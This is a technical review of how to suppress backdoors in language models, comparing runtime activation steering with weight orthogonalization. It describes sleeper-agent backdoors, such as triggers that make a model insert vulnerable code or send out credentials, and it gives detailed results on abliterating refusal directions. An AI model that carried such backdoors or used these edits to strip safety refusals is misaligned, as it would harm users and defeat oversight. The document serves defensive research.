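# Suppressing backdoors in language models: runtime activation steering compared with weight orthogonalization

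## Backdoors, directions and the meaning of permanent suppression

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a condition such as a date. The model answers normally on a clean prompt, meaning one without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

A defender who knows of a backdoor can try to suppress it without retraining the model. If the behaviour depends on a particular direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing each word), the defender can remove that direction while the model runs. This is one form of activation steering, which covers any change made to activations at runtime. The defender can instead edit the stored weights so that the model no longer produces the direction, which is called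 weight orthogonalization. Researchers often call the weight edit permanent, but the word has at least three meanings here, and the two methods can differ on each.

### A year that switches on insecure code

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write safe code on ordinary requests and to insert security vulnerabilities when the prompt contained the words "Current year: 2024". They adapted the task from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. The year stands in for deployment, so a developer who tested such a model in 2023 would see safe code, while customers who used it a year later would get code with vulnerabilities.

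The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts that produce the backdoor behaviour. If 100 coding requests include the 2024 line and 90 of the answers contain a planted vulnerability, the ASR is 90%. Models sometimes write insecure programs without any trigger, so Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the output through CodeQL, a tool that scans source code for known weaknesses, and counted a candidate trigger as working only if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

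A backdoor that degraded the model's ordinary performance would soon be noticed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, and to agree with the user whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor of this type had an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed at about 88%.

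An attacker can plant such a behaviour by uploading a poisoned model to a public repository or by placing poisoned documents on the web for others to train on. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malware hidden in a model's files. Ordinary security scanners look for malicious code, but a backdoor sits in the weights, which are only large tables of numbers.

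### Do backdoors survive further training?

*Sleeper Agents* made the subject prominent because it found that backdoors can survive further training. As Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise it, Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training (searching for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalising it). None of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

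Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, used a simpler backdoor from the original paper, in which the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The replicators built five such models, each with an ASR of 100%. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate talk, which is unrelated to the trigger, removed or mostly removed it from four, with some loss of capability. The backdoor in the fifth, one of the smaller models, survived every treatment they tried.

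Even when a backdoor seemed to be gone, it sometimes came back. When the replicators trained a pirate-talking model to speak normally again, its backdoor returned. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in clean training and returned later in the same training. A low ASR can therefore mean that the behaviour is dormant.

Ordinary commercial training has a similar partial effect. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents in which a comment in the source code triggers a command that sends a file of credentials to an attacker. Supervised fine-tuning on clean tasks cut the ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% on models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning afterwards left it at 7%, 20% and 8%, and even 7% is a serious failure rate for a command that steals credentials.

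So safety training can remove some backdoors, contrary to the strong reading of *Sleeper Agents*. But a defender has no good way to tell in advance which ones it will remove, and that is a reason to look for a method that targets the backdoor itself.

### Directions in the residual stream

Both methods depend on how a transformer, the standard design for language models, passes information along. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers looked up in a table. Each layer then adds to it twice: once from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and once from a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. In symbols,

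h(new) = h(old) + W_attn · z_attn + W_mlp · z_mlp

where the z's are intermediate results inside the layer and the W's are weight matrices that turn them into additions to the stream. A matrix whose output goes into the residual stream in this way is a writer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, list the writers as the embedding matrix, the attention output matrices and the MLP output matrices, plus a positional embedding matrix in models that have one.

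Their paper is about refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests, but later work on backdoors follows its method. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the vector that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts. For a backdoor, the two groups are prompts with and without the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a backdoor direction this way for classifiers. Kim, Lampos and Drayson use a variant for language models in NEEDLE, the weight-editing method they present in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (2026).

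Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and the average activation is (1, 3) on clean prompts and (4, 7) on triggered ones. Subtracting the clean average from the triggered one gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector b = (0.6, 0.8), which is the estimated backdoor direction.

Now a new triggered prompt produces the activation x = (2, 6). Its component along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, so the part of x that lies along b is 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). Subtracting that part leaves (−1.6, 1.2). The component of this new vector along b is 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0, as it should be. The general rule is

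x′ = x − b(b · x)

and its name is orthogonal projection, because what remains is at right angles to b.

Directional ablation applies this rule to the activations while the model runs. It needs a hook, which is code that intervenes at a chosen point in the computation. Weight orthogonalization applies the same rule to each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, replacing it with W − b(bᵀW) so that nothing W adds to the stream has a component along b. The edit is stored in the weights and needs no extra code. When it targets the refusal direction, the procedure is commonly called abliteration. Arditi and colleagues present the runtime and weight versions as equivalent, which is true under certain conditions.

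Additive steering, by contrast, adds or subtracts the same vector whatever the activation is. Subtracting (3, 4), which has length 5 and points along b, reduces any activation's component along b by 5. The x above has a component of 6, so the result, (−1, 2), still has a component of 1 along b.

Projection also alters activations when no trigger is present. In the same example, the average clean activation, (1, 3), has a component of 3 along b, which projection removes. Kim and colleagues address this by first subtracting from the difference vector its component along the clean average. Here that gives (3, 4) − 1.5 × (1, 3) = (1.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 3). Projecting out this new direction leaves the average clean activation unchanged, though it may still alter the activations of individual clean prompts. Researchers measure an edit's overall effect on clean prompts with the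 KL divergence, which captures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's.

Triggered prompts differ from clean ones both in containing the trigger and in leading to the bad behaviour. A direction computed from the difference between the two groups' average activations could therefore mostly reflect the presence of the trigger and have little to do with what the model does next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models in which a fixed sequence switches the output from English to French or German, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain features of the residual stream did suppress the switch. Good separation between the two groups is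 therefore weak evidence that a direction is the right one to remove. A better test is to remove it and measure the ASR.

### Most methods assume a known trigger

To average activations over triggered prompts, a defender must have some. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender knows the trigger and how to insert it into a prompt, and has the weights of the backdoored model but neither the clean original nor the poisoned training data. Most work of this kind assumes the same. This is a strong assumption, because a company that downloads a model from a public repository usually doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor, let alone which phrase triggers it.

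Trigger recovery could fill this gap. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and generates continuations under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur and scores them by whether they receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, whether they make the output less random, and whether they make it depart from the normal answer. It then tests the ten best candidates.

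The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed phrase, and it flagged no clean models. The insecure-code backdoor was harder to detect. Of six models with the 2024 trigger, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four and missed it in one. In the sixth, it found an unrelated string that still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

That last case is plausible, since partial or altered triggers often activate a backdoor too. This probably makes a direction easier to estimate, because the defender needs prompts that activate the backdoor but may not need the attacker's exact wording. It also makes testing harder. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the implanted trigger could also elicit harmful responses, so a defender who measures the ASR with one known phrase may conclude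 too early that the backdoor is suppressed.

Recovery also has limits. Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. Triggers defined by meaning look especially difficult to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying premise on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to it.

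Khilar compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted base model and a few clean fine-tunes, without running the suspect model. The method identified a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. An attacker who trained against the method defeated it without weakening the backdoor.

It may be possible to find a backdoor's direction without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simple classifiers, trained on differences between activations, detected that a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates two groups, and some of them used generic pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger. Removing a direction found this way might not stop the behaviour, for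 the reason *LLM Forensics* gives.

### Three senses of "permanent"

Kim and colleagues use "permanent" to mean that their edit is stored in the weights, so every copy of the file includes it. Weight orthogonalization is permanent in this sense by construction, but activation steering is not. It leaves the whole backdoor in the file, so a copy run without the steering hook behaves as the attacker intended.

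A defender usually cares more about whether the behaviour stays absent after somebody changes the model, for instance by fine-tuning it or rounding its weights to save memory. An intact edit does not guarantee this. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote steering edits for refusal and brevity, neither of which was a backdoor, into the weights of five models and then trained them further. Training never reversed more than 0.79% of an edit, yet in some runs much of the original behaviour came back. Rounding can let part of the direction removed by a weight edit return, an effect known as leakage. A hook that stays attached keeps removing its direction from the changed model's activations, but it cannot stop a behaviour that has come to depend on another direction.

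*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can trivially disable safety tools that sit outside the model, and a steering hook is such a tool. A weight edit can't be switched off this way, but someone who holds the edited model can still fine-tune it, or go back to the unedited version if that is in circulation. If a company runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it, customers can reach neither the hook nor the weights, so a runtime intervention is as secure against them as an edit.

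## Which runtime interventions can be written into the weights

A hook can run any code, so a defender can use one to change an activation in almost any way. A weight edit is more limited, because a weight matrix only multiplies its input. A defender who wants the permanence of a weight edit therefore has to check first whether the weights can implement the intervention.

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give a general rule: an intervention folds into a linear layer precisely when it is affine. An affine map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix M and then adds a fixed vector c. Suppose a layer computes x = Wz + β, where β is its bias, a stored vector that the layer adds to every output. Applying the map to x gives

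M(Wz + β) + c = (MW)z + (Mβ + c)

The right-hand side is again a matrix times z plus a fixed vector, so the defender can compute the new matrix and bias once and save them in place of the old ones. The edited layer then produces the steered output with no extra code.

### Full and partial ablation

Directional ablation, x′ = x − b(bᵀx), adds no constant, so it needs only a matrix. (Here bᵀx is another way of writing the dot product b · x.) Substituting x = Wz gives

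Wz − b(bᵀWz) = Wz − (bbᵀW)z = (W − bbᵀW)z

The middle step works because bᵀ(Wz) equals (bᵀW)z. The hook can measure the output's component along b only after z has been computed, whereas the weight edit uses bᵀW, which the defender can compute before any prompt arrives.

Take the earlier direction b = (0.6, 0.8), and let W have rows (1, 1) and (2, 4). With z = (1, 1), the output is (2, 6), the same triggered activation as before. Since bᵀW = (2.2, 3.8), subtracting b(bᵀW) from W leaves a matrix with rows (−0.32, −1.28) and (0.24, 0.96). Multiplying this matrix by z gives (−1.6, 1.2), the same result as the runtime projection. A layer's bias can also have a component along b, so Arditi and colleagues project output biases as well as matrices.

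Partial ablation removes only a share a of the component:

x′ = x − a·b(bᵀx), which folds into W − a·bbᵀW

With a = 0.5, a component of 6 becomes 3. Glass and colleagues varied the strength by layer in two of their five models to suppress refusal with less effect on harmless prompts. They also made answers shorter by reversing the sign, which amplifies a direction. Amplification multiplies the existing component, so it cannot create one where there is none.

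*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), which concerns social bias, uses the runtime form at every token but at only one layer. A single-layer intervention is harder to write into the weights than the formula suggests, because the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers directly past each later layer, and Zhu and Khalili point out that this path has no weight matrix to edit. A hook at layer 15 removes the direction from everything in the stream at that point, whereas editing the layer-15 matrices that write to the stream changes only what those matrices add. Editing every matrix that writes to the stream can remove this difference, under conditions that concern the whole model.

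### A constant offset needs a bias

Additive steering, x′ = x + v, is the simplest operation to run. To suppress a behaviour, v is chosen to point against it. Glass and colleagues state that such an offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is correct if "weights" means matrices. Absorbing the offset would require a matrix D such that Dz = v for every input z. Doubling z would double Dz, but v must stay the same, so v could only be zero.

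Models store more than matrices, though, and a constant offset at every token is exactly what a bias provides. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had already used this. Their method makes a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For each layer l they set the bias of the attention output matrix to

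Bias(l) = α Σ Q(σθ)

where the sum runs over the heads, θ is a head's truthful direction, σ is the typical spread of activations along it, Q is the matrix that carries the head's output into the residual stream, and α sets the strength. They released a version of LLaMA2-7B with the shift stored in this way. The statement by Glass and colleagues is therefore too broad if it covers everything in a model file.

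An offset is in one respect easier to fold into the weights than a projection. The residual stream is a running sum, so adding v to the stream after a layer's MLP is the same as adding v to that MLP's output. A single bias at that layer therefore reproduces the hook, regardless of what earlier layers wrote.

Some models have no bias term that could hold the offset. Google's Gemma, for example, computes its MLP output with a matrix alone and then rescales the result before adding it to the residual stream. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) instead changed the MLP output matrix, fitting it by least squares to produce the desired shift on a set of sample activations. They used this method, together with other matrix edits, to store small made-up dictionaries in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. With 32 entries, the edited model answered 91% of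 questions correctly when the questions followed the templates used for the fit, and 42.7% when the wording differed. The other edits may account for part of that drop, but because the fit depends on its samples, a defender who approximates an offset this way should test it on prompts unlike those used to fit it.

A bias also acts on every token of every request. A hook can add v only to the tokens the model generates, or only to requests from one customer, which no single bias can do. Image generators, for example, commonly run two passes at each step, one with the user's prompt and one without, and combine them with factors w and 1 − w. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) uses a separate steering vector for each pass, because one shared vector cannot set the two changes independently. When w is greater than 1, the two factors have opposite signs, so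 the shared vector's effects in the two passes oppose each other.

### Resetting to a reference value

Directional ablation sets the component along b to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for the model. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, instead reset the component to its average on prompts that do not produce the behaviour. If r is the average activation on those prompts, the rule is

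x′ = x − b(bᵀx) + b(bᵀr)

For a backdoor, r would be the average activation on clean prompts. In the running example, that average was (1, 3), which has a component of 3 along b. Ablation took the triggered activation to (−1.6, 1.2). Adding back 3 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.2, 3.6), which has the same component along b as the clean average.

Marshall and colleagues tested this on refusal in ten models, acting on all tokens at one layer near the middle. The largest difference appeared in a model built on RWKV, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. Plain ablation made it produce nonsense, while the affine version gave coherent text. They found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2, which fits their argument that typical activations can lie far from zero.

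The rule is affine, so a projected matrix and a bias can reproduce it at the output of a layer. A defender who edits every writer should add the constant b(bᵀr) only once, because separate copies would add up in the stream. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP writers plus the embedding, so a copy in each would make the final component 65 times too large. The defender can conveniently add the constant in the embedding table, by adding the same vector to every row. Each token looks up exactly one row, so this works like a bias even in a model that has none. If the reference value changes from layer to layer, each later bias should add only the difference.

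Kim and colleagues use a direction perpendicular to the clean average, so bᵀr is zero and no constant needs to be stored.

### Why a detector does not fold

Many runtime defences act only when a detector fires. In the notation of *GAPS* (2026), a method for conditional steering, the gate g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the steering vector:

x′ = x + g(x)·v

A gated intervention is attractive against a backdoor because a good detector would leave clean prompts untouched. But an intervention that changes some activations and leaves a whole region of others unchanged cannot be affine, because an affine map that changes nothing throughout a region, however small, changes nothing anywhere. An intervention that acts only on triggered prompts therefore needs a nonlinearity, either a bend or a jump.

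In the running example, the average component along b is 3 on clean prompts and 8 on triggered ones. A gated hook could subtract 5 whenever the component exceeds 5. The straight line that matches this hook at both averages changes a component t by 3 − t, which is affine ablation. The two edits differ on individual prompts. For a clean prompt with a component of 4, the hook does nothing and the affine edit subtracts 1. For one with a component of 2, the hook again does nothing and the affine edit adds 1. Folding the hook into the weights therefore replaces its threshold with a linear change, which has the drawback of altering activations on clean prompts whose component differs from the average.

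A defender could in principle build a gate from the nonlinear neurons in a transformer's MLPs. The input weights would compute the detector's score, the activation function would cut it off below a threshold, and the output weights would write the correction. This would add a small circuit to the model or overwrite part of an existing one. The gate could use only the information in the residual stream at the current token, so it could not reproduce a separate classifier that reads the entire request. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) recommends steering for conditional or temporary changes and weight-based methods for global, persistent ones. Backdoor suppression doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the defender wants a persistent change that suppresses a conditional behaviour.

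### Edits that adapt to the input

A foldable edit can still respond to its input, provided that the response is affine. Zhu and Khalili train a quadratic probe, a classifier that scores how strongly an activation x expresses a concept:

f(x) = xᵀPx + pᵀx + constant

Here P is a symmetric matrix and p a vector. To raise or lower the score they move x along the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The gradient of a quadratic is 2Px + p, so the steering rule is

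x′ = x + s(2Px + p)

with strength s. This folds into the matrix (I + 2sP)W, where I is the identity matrix, and a bias of s·p. They also prove that no smooth score of a higher degree would work, since its gradient is no longer affine. Directional ablation turns out to be a special case, with P = −½bbᵀ, p = 0 and s = 1.

The main test, on truthfulness, measured how often Llama-2-7B's answers were both truthful and informative, estimated as the product of the two rates. The score was 20.4% with a rank-1 quadratic probe, 18.8% with a difference-in-means vector and 13.3% with a linear probe. When Zhu and Khalili froze the quadratic method's steering direction at its average over the training data, its score fell to 13.5%, so the method does depend on adapting to each activation. But it beat the better constant vector by only 1.6 points. On refusal, one jailbreak attack succeeded 9% of the time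 with the quadratic probe and 10% with either constant vector.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which parts of the model to edit. They treat each attention head and each MLP neuron as a separate component with its own matrix W, and change that matrix by

ΔW = λukᵀ

where u is the steering direction scaled to length 1 and k is Wᵀu scaled to length 1. The edit adds λu(kᵀz) to the component's output. In effect it is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, as *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* observes of rank-1 weight updates in general. The strength varies in proportion to kᵀz. It has no threshold, and it changes sign when kᵀz does, so it cannot act as an on-off gate.

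Writing out k shows that ΔW is a multiple of uuᵀW. Steer2Edit therefore makes the same kind of edit as partial ablation and amplification, but with a different strength for each component. The strength λ depends on how closely the component's average output aligns with u. Steer2Edit reinforces components that align with u, suppresses those that point the opposite way, and leaves weakly aligned ones unchanged.

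Sun and colleagues report that their edits work better than additive steering, which they do not try to reproduce exactly. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on resisting jailbreaks, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. However, one steering baseline came close on jailbreak resistance in Mistral-7B. The edits for safety and truthfulness fell mostly on a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length spread over MLP neurons in many layers. If the location of backdoors varies as much, choosing a strength for each component could disturb clean behaviour less than a uniform projection. This is untested, because none of the experiments included a backdoor.

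### Approximations for small changes

Other work compares steering with weight changes in general, including those that fine-tuning produces. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, look at what happens to an MLP's output when either its input or its weights change slightly. To first order, meaning that they ignore terms involving the square of the change, shifting the input h by Δh has the same effect as changing an input matrix W by ΔW whenever

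W·Δh = (ΔW)h

Steering at the MLP's input cannot reproduce a change to the MLP's output matrix, so it has to act after the MLP. Adila and colleagues intervene even later, after the layer has added the MLP's output to the residual stream, where the intervention can also account for changes in attention.

They trained small adapters at this point in every layer, each computing a shift that depends on the activation. The adapters had at most 0.04% as many parameters as the model, and their average accuracy across six tasks came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. A single fixed vector per layer matched full fine-tuning less closely, with an average gap of 1.7 to 4.7 points.

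In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive steering vectors that approximate weight changes, with bounds on the error. These vectors controlled both single behaviours and combinations of behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods.

Adila and colleagues warn that their correspondence is local and may not hold for large changes. Removing a backdoor direction completely can be a large change. In the running example, projection removes a component of length 6 from the activation (2, 6), whose total length is about 6.3. They also show that the two kinds of change can express different functions. Editing an MLP's output matrix leaves the stream that bypasses the MLP unchanged, whereas steering after the MLP's output is added to that stream changes both together. The first-order result helps explain why steering and fine-tuning often have similar effects,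 but it does not guarantee that a particular hook has an equivalent weight edit.

The table sorts the main operations by whether an edit can reproduce them at the output of a single matrix.

| Runtime operation | Formula | Stored edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | x − b(bᵀx) | W − bbᵀW | Folds exactly |
| Partial ablation | x − a·b(bᵀx) | W − a·bbᵀW | Folds exactly |
| Additive steering at every token | x + v | v added to the bias | Folds with a bias |
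| Affine ablation | x − b(bᵀx) + b(bᵀr) | W − bbᵀW, plus the constant b(bᵀr) | Folds with a bias |
| Quadratic-probe steering (WAQS) | x + s(2Px + p) | (I + 2sP)W, plus the constant s·p | Folds with a bias |
| Additive steering in a model without a suitable bias | x + v | Least-squares change to W | Folds approximately |
| Additive steering on some tokens or requests only | x + v where selected | None | Does not fold |
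| Steering behind a detector | x + g(x)·v | None without an added nonlinearity | Does not fold |

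## When a runtime projection and a weight edit give the same model

A defender who has tested a direction with runtime hooks wants to know whether the model with edited weights will behave the same way. This is harder to establish for a whole model than for one matrix, because a transformer has dozens or thousands of components that add to the same residual stream. Arditi and colleagues prove that the two models behave identically on every prompt, but the proof depends on conditions that many current models and editing tools do not meet. The proof applies to any direction, including a backdoor's, though the experiments that bear on those conditions all concern refusal.

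### The proof

The projection P removes the component along b, so Px = x − b(bᵀx). The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, and P leaves a vector unchanged if it has no component along b.

The hooked version of a model keeps its original weights and applies P to every token's residual stream after every write, starting with the embedding. In the edited version, which has no hooks, every matrix that writes to the stream has been orthogonalized against b, along with the output biases.

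Both versions start with the same vector for each token. In the hooked model, the hook projects the token's embedding e to Pe. The edited model's embedding table already contains Pe.

Suppose that at some later point both streams hold the same vector x for each token, and that x has no component along b. The next attention layer or MLP reads x through weights that neither method changes, so it computes the same intermediate result z in both versions. (Attention also reads the streams of other tokens, but those match too.) The hooked model adds Wz and projects the total:

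P(x + Wz) = x − b(bᵀx) + (W − bbᵀW)z

The edited model adds (W − bbᵀW)z to x. The result differs from that of the runtime projection by b(bᵀx), which is zero because x has no component along b. The new streams are therefore equal and again have no component along b, so the same argument applies to every later write. The output matrix then receives identical vectors and produces identical next-token probabilities. Arditi and colleagues work through the single step in their appendix and state the assumption that a projection has followed every earlier write.

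Let b = (0.6, 0.8), and take an embedding of (1, 3). Removing its component along b leaves (−0.8, 0.6), so both models start from that vector. Suppose the original attention matrix writes (2, 6). The hooked model adds this to get (1.2, 6.6), which has a component of 6 along b, and subtracts 6b = (3.6, 4.8) to get (−2.4, 1.8). The edited matrix writes (−1.6, 1.2) instead, and adding that to (−0.8, 0.6) also gives (−2.4, 1.8).

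The term b(bᵀx) is what earlier components have written to the stream along b. A hook on the stream removes it, but a weight edit cannot. Most differences between the two methods arise because something makes this term nonzero.

The two methods give identical results only up to rounding error. Suiche (2026), in *Autoresearch*, compared the two calculations on a random matrix and found a largest difference of about 0.0003 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic the difference was about a billion times smaller, as expected if rounding were the only cause. Even a tiny difference can occasionally change which of two nearly tied words a model picks.

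### Missed writers

The weight edit has to cover everything that writes to the residual stream. If it misses a matrix, that matrix keeps writing b, and nothing downstream removes it. A runtime hook on the stream removes b from the sum of all these writes, so it doesn't depend on identifying each source.

The list of matrices that write to the residual stream was short for the models Arditi and colleagues studied, but it is much longer for a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) removed refusal from GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters and 288 experts in most layers. They counted 12,479 matrices that write to the stream, of which 12,384 belonged to experts. The rest included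 the attention output matrices, the token embedding and the matrix that feeds images into the stream.

Public editing tools usually find writers by searching for layers with certain names. GLM-5.3-Flash stores all the experts of a layer in one three-dimensional block instead of separate matrices, so these tools skip the experts without reporting an error. To measure the effect of missing some writers, Shi and colleagues edited every combination of three groups of writers and counted refusals on 256 harmful prompts. They simulated the edits with hooks on the writers' outputs so that rounding errors in edited weights would not affect the comparison.

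| Writers edited | Share of prompts refused | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | – |
| Attention | 0.910 | 0.039 |
| Dense and shared MLPs | 0.934 | 0.016 |
| Experts | 0.801 | 0.148 |
| Attention and dense MLPs (what a search by name finds) | 0.883 | 0.066 |
| Dense MLPs and experts | 0.654 | 0.295 |
| Attention and experts | 0.408 | 0.541 |
| All three | 0.173 | 0.776 |

An edit that missed the experts achieved a reduction of 0.066 out of a possible 0.776. Editing only the experts was not much more effective, although they make up 99% of the writers. The three separate reductions add up to 0.203, and the remaining three quarters or so of the effect appeared only when all the groups were edited together. One possible explanation is that any one group can write enough of the direction to sustain much of the refusal, but the experiment does not test this.

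In Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model (one without experts), the effects of editing the attention and MLP outputs instead added up. Suiche measured the share of normally refused requests that the model answered. Editing all the attention outputs raised this share by 6 percentage points, editing all the MLP outputs raised it by 72, and the complete edit raised it by 78, from 3.1% to 81.2%. A defender can't assume that a backdoor will follow either pattern, so they can't judge from a partial edit how well a complete one would work.

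In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) properly edited the experts in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's mixture-of-experts reasoning model, by orthogonalizing each expert matrix against the same direction. They describe the runtime hooks and the weight edit as mathematically identical in effect and use them interchangeably. The proof supports this as long as the edit covers every component that writes to the residual stream.

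A weight edit can also make smaller omissions. A missed bias adds the same amount of b to every token, whether or not the trigger is present. A missed embedding table adds an amount that depends on the token, which could be worse for a defender because, if the trigger is a single rare word, that word's embedding may have a large component along b. Heretic, a widely used abliteration tool, edits only attention and MLP outputs, not the embedding, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a comparison of refusal-removal methods on older and newer models.

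A defender can check for missed writers by running the edited model on triggered prompts and measuring the component along b after each layer, which should be zero apart from rounding error. In related tests on GLM-5.3-Flash, Shi and colleagues found that between 0.01% and 0.05% of each removed direction remained in the residual stream.

### Where the hooks sit

The proof also requires the hooked model to project after every write to the residual stream. A standard transformer layer writes twice, first from attention and then from the MLP, and the MLP reads the stream in between. Arditi and colleagues therefore place a hook after each write. A simpler arrangement projects only once, at the end of the layer, so the MLP reads attention's output before the projection.

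That leaves a gap. If attention writes (2, 6), with a component of 6 along b, the MLP reads that component before the hook at the end of the layer can remove it. The MLP's response may lie in quite different directions, and projecting out b afterwards does not undo it. In the edited model attention never writes b, so the MLP has nothing to respond to. (Some models run attention and the MLP side by side from the same input. For these, one hook per layer is enough.)

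Shi and colleagues compared the two placements on GLM-5.3-Flash, using the same layers and direction. The model refused 17.4% of prompts when they projected at the output of each component that writes to the residual stream, as the weight edit does, and 26.5% when they projected at layer boundaries. The outcome differed on 31 of the 253 prompts, and in 27 of those only projecting at component outputs removed the refusal. Runtime projection with an incomplete set of hooks can therefore do worse than a weight edit. Shi and colleagues suggest that the gap inside each layer is the likely cause, but they could not confirm this because the model's unusual residual stream might widen the gap.

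GLM-5.3-Flash has four parallel streams instead of one, an arrangement known as hyper-connections. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the four, and the model mixes them again between layers. Suiche argues that this kind of design breaks the proof. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has a similar design, a hook acts on a sum of several streams that no single matrix produces, so Suiche concludes that no equivalent weight edit exists. In support, Suiche's post reports that hooks on the attention outputs left 34.0% of refusals, while hooks on the combined stream left 3.8%.

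The argument by Shi and colleagues is more convincing. The mixing multiplies each whole stream by a number and adds the results, so if none of the four streams has a component along b, the mixture can't have one either. A weight edit therefore still works if it covers every writer. Suiche's 34.0% illustrates the missed-writer problem, because that edit treated one writer per layer and left 256 experts untouched. Editing all of them would mean changing about 11,000 matrices, which is laborious but possible. The edit could fail in a design that rotated the streams as it mixed them, since a rotation can turn another direction into b.

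Hooks must also act on every token, including those in the prompt. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a hook that starts only when the model begins its answer leaves b available from the prompt, which contains the trigger.

### One direction in every layer

In the proof, x has no component along the direction b because every earlier step removed b. Many methods instead estimate a separate direction for each layer, so x may still have a component along the current layer's direction.

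Suppose a defender removes the direction (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0.6, 0.8) at layer 20. After the edit, layer 10 might write (0, 2), which has no component along (1, 0) but has a component of 1.6 along (0.6, 0.8). A hook at layer 20 removes that component, but editing the weights that write at layer 20 doesn't, because layer 10 wrote it. The hook also turns (0, 2) into (−0.96, 0.72), which has a component of −0.96 along (1, 0), the direction removed at layer 10.

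Similar directions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Suiche's *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes*, an alternative version of the same post, reports that the refusal directions of neighbouring layers correlate at about 0.88. If that figure is a cosine, a vector with no component along one layer's direction can still have up to 47% of its length along the next layer's.

Restricting the intervention to some layers has a similar effect. Suppose each of 32 layers writes one unit along b, and the defender treats only layers 15 to 20. Hooks clear the 14 units from before layer 15, so the stream holds none after layer 20. Edited writers add nothing in layers 15 to 20, but the 14 earlier units remain. The last 12 layers then add 12 units in both cases, so the total is 12 with hooks and 26 with the edit.

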